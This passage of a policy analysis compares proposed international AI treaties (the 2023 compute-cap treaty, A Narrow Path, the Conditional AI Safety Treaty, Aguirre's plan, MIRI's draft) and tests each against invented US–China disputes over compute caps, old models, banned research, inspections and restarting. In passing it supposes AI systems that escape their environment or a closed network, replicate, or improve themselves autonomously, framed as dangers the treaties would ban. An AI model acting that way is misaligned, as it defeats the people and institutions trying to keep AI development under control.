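Finke found no specific criteria for ending the whole treaty in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early. An AI agreement with a written test for resumption would therefore be unusual. The qualities Finke uses to rate possible tests include accuracy, meaning that passing the test shows a real fall in risk, and verifiability, meaning that the parties can tell whether someone has passed it.

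| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparation, including expert consensus | High | Medium |

The "medium" score for expert consensus seems generous, because two governments could easily read the same survey differently. The incident test's score is also too high. Finke points out that someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose, and that a safe record with restricted models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Public support is not among the conditions Finke considers.

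Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties can't agree on them by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. The five-year term gives negotiators time to see how research develops under a halt before they set the conditions for ending it.

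But an extension also requires consent. If the United States wanted one and China refused, the agreement would presumably expire, and companies could resume development without any evidence of safety. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected this could spend the final years preparing, for instance by building data centres. Under MIRI's draft, the limits would instead stay in force.

Finke would also let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, a third of the period in MIRI's draft. That is about how long the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre took, and the notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly starts building one. A member that wanted to race could use the same exit, and the recommendation doesn't require a departing member to give up its chips. Negotiators could keep the five-year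 schedule but leave the limits in force if talks failed. That would remove the reward for stalling, though a government that feared being bound indefinitely might then refuse to join.

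## Five disputed situations judged under each text

The wording of an agreement matters most when two governments accept the same facts but disagree about what follows. The five longer texts would give them very different clauses to cite. For example, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a training cap a thousand times higher than the caps in the two texts written as treaty articles, and only MIRI's draft restricts research by people.

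| | 2023 treaty | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional treaty | Aguirre | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | $10^{24}$ FLOP, covering possession and use | Licence above $10^{25}$ FLOP, plus bans on certain behaviour | None fixed; institutes choose when audits begin | $10^{27}$ FLOP and $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for post-training |
| Chip declaration | States report "large concentrations" | Licensed data centres track hardware | States track sales and inspect data centres | Owners report computation | States register clusters above 16 H100s |
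| Research ban | None | AI may not play a major role in improving AI | None | None | Much better training methods and AI chips |
| Who finds a breach | Nobody | National regulators, later international institutions | Institutes judge models; no rule for judging states | An agency oversees, with no stated power to rule | The United States and China, probably by consensus |
| Condition for resuming | An agency has "compelling evidence" of safety | A stable international system, then new safety science | None stated | An increase is "safe and advisable" | None in the articles |
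| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Left to the final treaty | Left to the final treaty | Left to the final treaty | Twelve months' notice, giving up the chips |

Negotiators who used one of the three policy proposals would need to write a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks one unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state leaving on either ground must give at least a year's notice.

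In the invented situations below, the United States and China have both joined, and the text under discussion is in force.

### Two stages of training that together exceed the cap

An American company pre-trains a model with $9.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, then uses another $9 \times 10^{22}$ for reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The total is $1.04 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. China says the company has exceeded a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the United States replies that each stage stayed within its own limit.

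MIRI's draft clearly favours the United States. It defines pre-training as the training run that first optimises a model's parameters, and post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". The company therefore carried out two runs, each below its limit, and no article requires their compute to be added together. Both runs exceeded $10^{22}$ FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors had to approve each in writing, and China has little basis for complaint if they did.

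The answer would change if the company had used the last $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train on more general text. The draft describes pre-training as learning general patterns from large datasets before any adaptation to a task. More general training would therefore seem to continue the original run, putting it 4 percent over the cap. Developers often move gradually from general text to selected problems, so a company near the limit would choose carefully where to say pre-training ended. Inspectors could at least check its account against the training data, which the government must report before each run begins.

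The 2023 treaty supports both sides. It doesn't define a training run, because its cap applies to systems and depends on the compute "required to develop" them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines compute as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. China would argue that the finished system needed both stages of training, which is the more natural reading. But if the company trained in a 16-bit format, the United States could convert the total to the treaty's 32-bit operations and get $5.2 \times 10^{23}$. China might then add the computation used to test the model during development, since the definition includes validation.

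Under Aguirre's rule, the two stages clearly count as one total, which is about a thousandth of the cap. Both texts are precise, but if both stages were a thousand times larger, Aguirre's rule would prohibit the model, while MIRI's draft, with its limits raised by the same factor, would still permit it.

*A Narrow Path* also gives a clear answer at this size, because the total is about a tenth of the threshold for a training licence. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives no answer until the institutes decide how to count. Their choice would matter less than under a ban, since a model above the threshold would face audits but could still go ahead.

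None of the texts sets a margin of error. The company's pre-training run was only 5 percent below MIRI's cap, and an estimate from the model's size and training data could easily be wrong by more than that. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. Because nobody could predict the strength of an explosion exactly, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and not count as violations. A compute agreement could copy this, but it would need to limit how often a company could use the allowance. Otherwise developers would treat the cap plus the margin as the real cap.

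### A large model from before the agreement

A company used $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a 16-bit format to train a model before the agreement. A Chinese ministry keeps running the model, and the United States demands that the ministry switch it off.

The United States would be right under the 2023 treaty, which bans the use and possession of such models regardless of their age. Counting each 16-bit operation as half a 32-bit one would still leave $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, twice the cap. The treaty also requires emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, and suggests cutting off outside access as one method.

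China would be right under MIRI's draft, because the draft's FLOP limits restrict training, not use. The ministry would need to keep any large cluster in a declared facility and obey the limits on further training. Aguirre's caps would also let the model run if it stayed below the speed limit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would permit it too, since even a finding of unacceptable risk pauses only development.

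*A Narrow Path* allows two answers. The model is too small to need a training licence, but the ban on AIs that can break out of their environment doesn't depend on size or age. If American experts believed the model could escape from a closed network and Chinese experts disagreed, the compute threshold would not settle the disagreement.

A dispute about the facts could be harder to settle than one about the law. Suppose American intelligence reports that the company finished the model a week after the agreement took effect. Under MIRI's draft, the training run would be a prohibited attempt to build superintelligence, though it would have been lawful a few weeks earlier. A file of parameters carries no reliable date, a company can alter its records, and the draft requires a register of chips but not of existing models.

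Negotiators could close this gap with digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a standard program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Each government could deposit the codes of its large models on the day the agreement took effect, without revealing the models. An inspector could later check whether a disputed model's code was on the list. The owner would have to deposit a new code after every permitted round of post-training. Armed forces might still object, because the list would reveal how many models they had.

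An exemption for old models also gives companies a reason to rush their training. If governments announced the starting date a year ahead, companies could spend that year training the largest models they could afford. An earlier cut-off, such as the day negotiations began, would remove this incentive, but companies that had invested in good faith after that day would lose their models.

Old models could also become more capable without further training. Scher and colleagues want MIRI's proposed Technical Body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. But Article XIII authorises tests only of models that developers create through declared training or post-training. The Chinese ministry's model falls outside that description unless somebody trains it further, so the Technical Body would have no clear right to test it. Extending the article to cover every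 model above the limits would be a sensible correction.

### A small model that performs unusually well

An American laboratory trains a model with $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, below every cap. In tests, the model matches systems trained with ten times as much compute. China accuses the laboratory of using banned research.

The test results alone would not prove the accusation. The laboratory may have trained its model on a larger model's answers, found better data or let the model practise on questions like those in the tests. It may also have used methods that were public before the agreement. If the older systems date from two years before the agreement, progress during those two years at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's drafters assume would explain most of the gain, without any research after the agreement.

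Only MIRI's draft has a ban that clearly covers such research by people. China's simplest argument under it would be procedural. Inspectors from both countries have to approve a run of this size and check that its code uses only listed techniques. If the laboratory never asked for approval, the run itself was a breach, and China would not have to prove anything about research. If Chinese inspectors did approve it, China would have to explain what they missed, such as hidden code or an unlisted method of preparing the data.

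Suppose China then obtained messages showing that the laboratory's staff had invented the method after the agreement took effect. Most people would agree that a tenfold saving is "dramatic", the word the draft uses for restricted savings. But if the Technical Body had never classified the method, China could invoke only the general promise in Article I, and the United States could answer that nobody had told the laboratory to stop. Both arguments have support in the draft, and the two governments would have to settle the dispute themselves.

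The research would be lawful under three of the other texts. The 2023 treaty has no research ban, so China would have to argue that the model itself was human-level AI. Its Article XI lets any state adopt extra rules based on test scores or parameter counts, but China could apply those only within its own jurisdiction. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that governments would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous work, such as AI that replicates or can improve itself autonomously, but a more efficient training method would not usually fall into that category. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes would test whether the model was dangerous, regardless of how efficiently the laboratory had trained it.

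Under *A Narrow Path*, the answer again depends on whether AI played a major role in the research, which would make it unlawful. If an engineer and a coding assistant worked together on every experiment, their records could support either conclusion about AI's role.

China might do better to ask for a lower cap than to pursue the accusation. If $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP now achieves what once took $8 \times 10^{24}$, cutting the cap to $10^{23}$ would restore the original margin, regardless of who discovered the method. The agencies in the 2023 treaty and Aguirre's plan could adjust their caps for this reason, and so could MIRI's Technical Body if neither superpower vetoed the change. The United States would lose its laboratory's advantage but would not have to admit that anyone had cheated.

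### An undeclared site and a refused inspection

Chinese intelligence officers believe that an American military base holds 1,000 undeclared H100s. The United States refuses to let inspectors in.

| Text | What China may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | Consult the United States, alert other parties or withdraw | Talks at once; withdrawal takes six months |
| *A Narrow Path* | Use whatever procedure its international institutions provide | Once they exist |
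| Conditional treaty | No response specified | No timetable |
| Aguirre | No response specified | No timetable |
| MIRI draft | Demand an explanation, block American training runs and chip transfers, impose sanctions, or attack as a last resort | Explanation due in five days; blocking at once; force after milder measures, or sooner in an emergency |

Under the 2023 treaty, the United States has promised only to negotiate a protocol for investigations, so its refusal is not a breach. Its failure to declare the chips might be, if a thousand chips count as a large concentration.

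China could also invoke the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a party suspend a treaty if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often use disarmament agreements to illustrate this rule. China would first have to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If the United States objected, the two countries would have to seek a peaceful settlement. In three months, 1,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and in the six months needed for withdrawal they could complete fifteen.

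Under MIRI's draft, the refusal is not a breach either, because the United States can stop the Executive Council from calling for an inspection. But China's inspectors could withhold approval from every American training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and China could veto the Technical Body's approval of chip transfers, including those between two American data centres. China could start both measures on the day of the refusal and reverse them as soon as inspectors were let in.

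These vetoes could be more useful than most of the measures the draft lists, although it does not present them as penalties. American companies could not train new medium-sized models lawfully or install new chips, so they would press their government to open the base. The United States could retaliate in the same way, which would hurt both countries' AI industries. Vetoes would still be much safer than a military strike, and negotiators should consider making them an official response.

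It is much less clear whether China could lawfully use force, because undeclared chips alone don't trigger the draft's presumption that somebody is building superintelligence. China could argue that nobody hides a thousand AI chips on a military base for an innocent reason. The United States could reply that the chips analyse satellite images. Although a mistake could start a war, the draft supports both conclusions about whether force would be lawful.

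Aguirre's plan might give one side a technical advantage. If the chips needed regular permission to keep working, the company that sold them could withhold that permission. An American base would probably use chips from an American company, so this would help Washington much more often than Beijing. Aguirre also notes that an agreement would not need a global enforcer, because each country could enforce the rules at home. In this case, the United States would have to enforce them against its own armed forces.

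The Conditional AI Safety Treaty calls for inspections of data centres but sets no consequence for refusing one. Under *A Narrow Path*, China could use only ordinary diplomacy until the planned international institutions existed.

MIRI cites a similar real case. In February 1993 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, relying partly on intelligence from member states, demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, although China voted against the decision. The finding did not get inspectors into the sites, but it gave other governments an official judgement to act on, about five weeks after the board's demand and without North Korea's consent. MIRI's draft offers no reliable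 way to get such a judgement against either superpower.

### A dispute about whether it is safe to restart

After years of research, the United States announces that scientists have met the safety conditions for developing more powerful AI. China disagrees.

Under MIRI's draft, the announcement would have no legal effect, because the articles set no conditions that anyone could declare met. The limits would stay in force until both governments agreed to change them. The 2023 treaty would also keep its ban in place by default, since only the agency it plans to create could judge the evidence compelling.

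Aguirre's caps would also stay in place, but the two governments could disagree about who may lift them. The United States would cite the agency's power to raise a cap, and China would cite the requirement of an "international agreed lift".

*A Narrow Path* also allows two outcomes, depending on whether an international treaty already bound the United States or Congress could still end the domestic halt on its own.

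The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no voting rule, so it doesn't specify what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree about ending a pause. If they disagreed about a model that nobody had paused, development would continue, which is the opposite of the result under the other texts.

The strength of a default depends on how hard it is to leave the treaty. Under the 2023 treaty, China's disagreement could delay the United States by only six months, the time it takes to leave. Under MIRI's draft, leaving would take a year, and the United States would lose its chips.

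It would be more dangerous if the United States stayed in MIRI's agreement but began a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, insisting that the danger had passed. The run would violate Article IV. But the Council would probably need American consent to declare a breach, so the same rule that keeps the limits in force would let the United States block a finding against itself. China could still respond alone. Because the run would be unauthorised and above the limit, the draft would presume that its purpose was superintelligence, and China could claim a right to attack the data centre.

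A scientific disagreement could therefore lead to a military crisis within days. To prevent this, the agreement could require a government to submit its evidence for restarting to a panel of scientists that both countries had chosen in advance. The panel could approve a single supervised run without ending the halt. China might still reject a favourable report, but it would have had months to examine the evidence before anyone started the chips.

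### Clear rules for models, unclear rules for governments

| Situation | 2023 treaty | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional treaty | Aguirre | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages of training exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP | Two answers | Lawful | No answer | Lawful | Lawful, if approved |
| A state runs an old model | Breach | Two answers | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| A small model performs unusually well | Lawful research | Two answers | Lawful research | Lawful research | Two answers |
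| A state refuses an inspection | Talk or withdraw | No answer | No answer | No answer | Two answers |
| The powers disagree about restarting | Halt continues | Two answers | No answer | Two answers | Halt continues |

Drafters have found it much easier to write rules for AI systems than for the governments that control them. The answer is clear in ten of the fifteen cases about models, but in only three of the ten about refused inspections and restarting.

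The 2023 treaty gives a clear answer in four of the five situations, more than any other text, but that doesn't make it the best one. Some of its answers are clear because it bans a whole category of models without exceptions, and others because it gives a government so few options. MIRI's draft gives fewer clear answers partly because it covers more. For example, it includes a research ban, which the 2023 treaty lacks, so disputes can arise over what research is banned.

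Numerical limits gave the clearest results for individual models, but they need regular revision as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The 2023 treaty requires its parties to meet only once a year. MIRI's draft schedules review conferences every three years, although its Technical Body could propose changes sooner. Scholefield and colleagues also point to the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a vetoed Californian bill, each of which made a single public authority responsible for revising its threshold. Rival governments would find it much harder to trust one authority with that power.

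Rules about behaviour should last longer than rules tied to today's chips and training methods. A ban on AI that can escape, for example, will still make sense if developers abandon both. But the behavioural rules in *A Narrow Path* led to two possible answers for the old model and two for the efficient one. Testers can disagree about what a system can do, and companies can describe the same work in different ways.

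Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The history of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests supports them only in part. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew the limit, but they had to estimate the size of each other's explosions from seismic measurements and disagreed about how to convert those into kilotons. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The treaty took effect only in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, once a joint experiment and a new protocol had given each side better ways to measure the other's tests.

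The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had an equally exact rule, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that could fly farther than 500 kilometres. Russia later gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. The two countries could discuss the matter in a joint commission, but it could not rule against either of them. The United States withdrew in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

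A compute cap could fail in the same way. The United States and China might both accept $10^{24}$ FLOP as the limit and still disagree about whether a particular run used $9 \times 10^{23}$ or $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. An independent body with access to the chips and authority to decide could settle that dispute and also interpret a badly worded definition.
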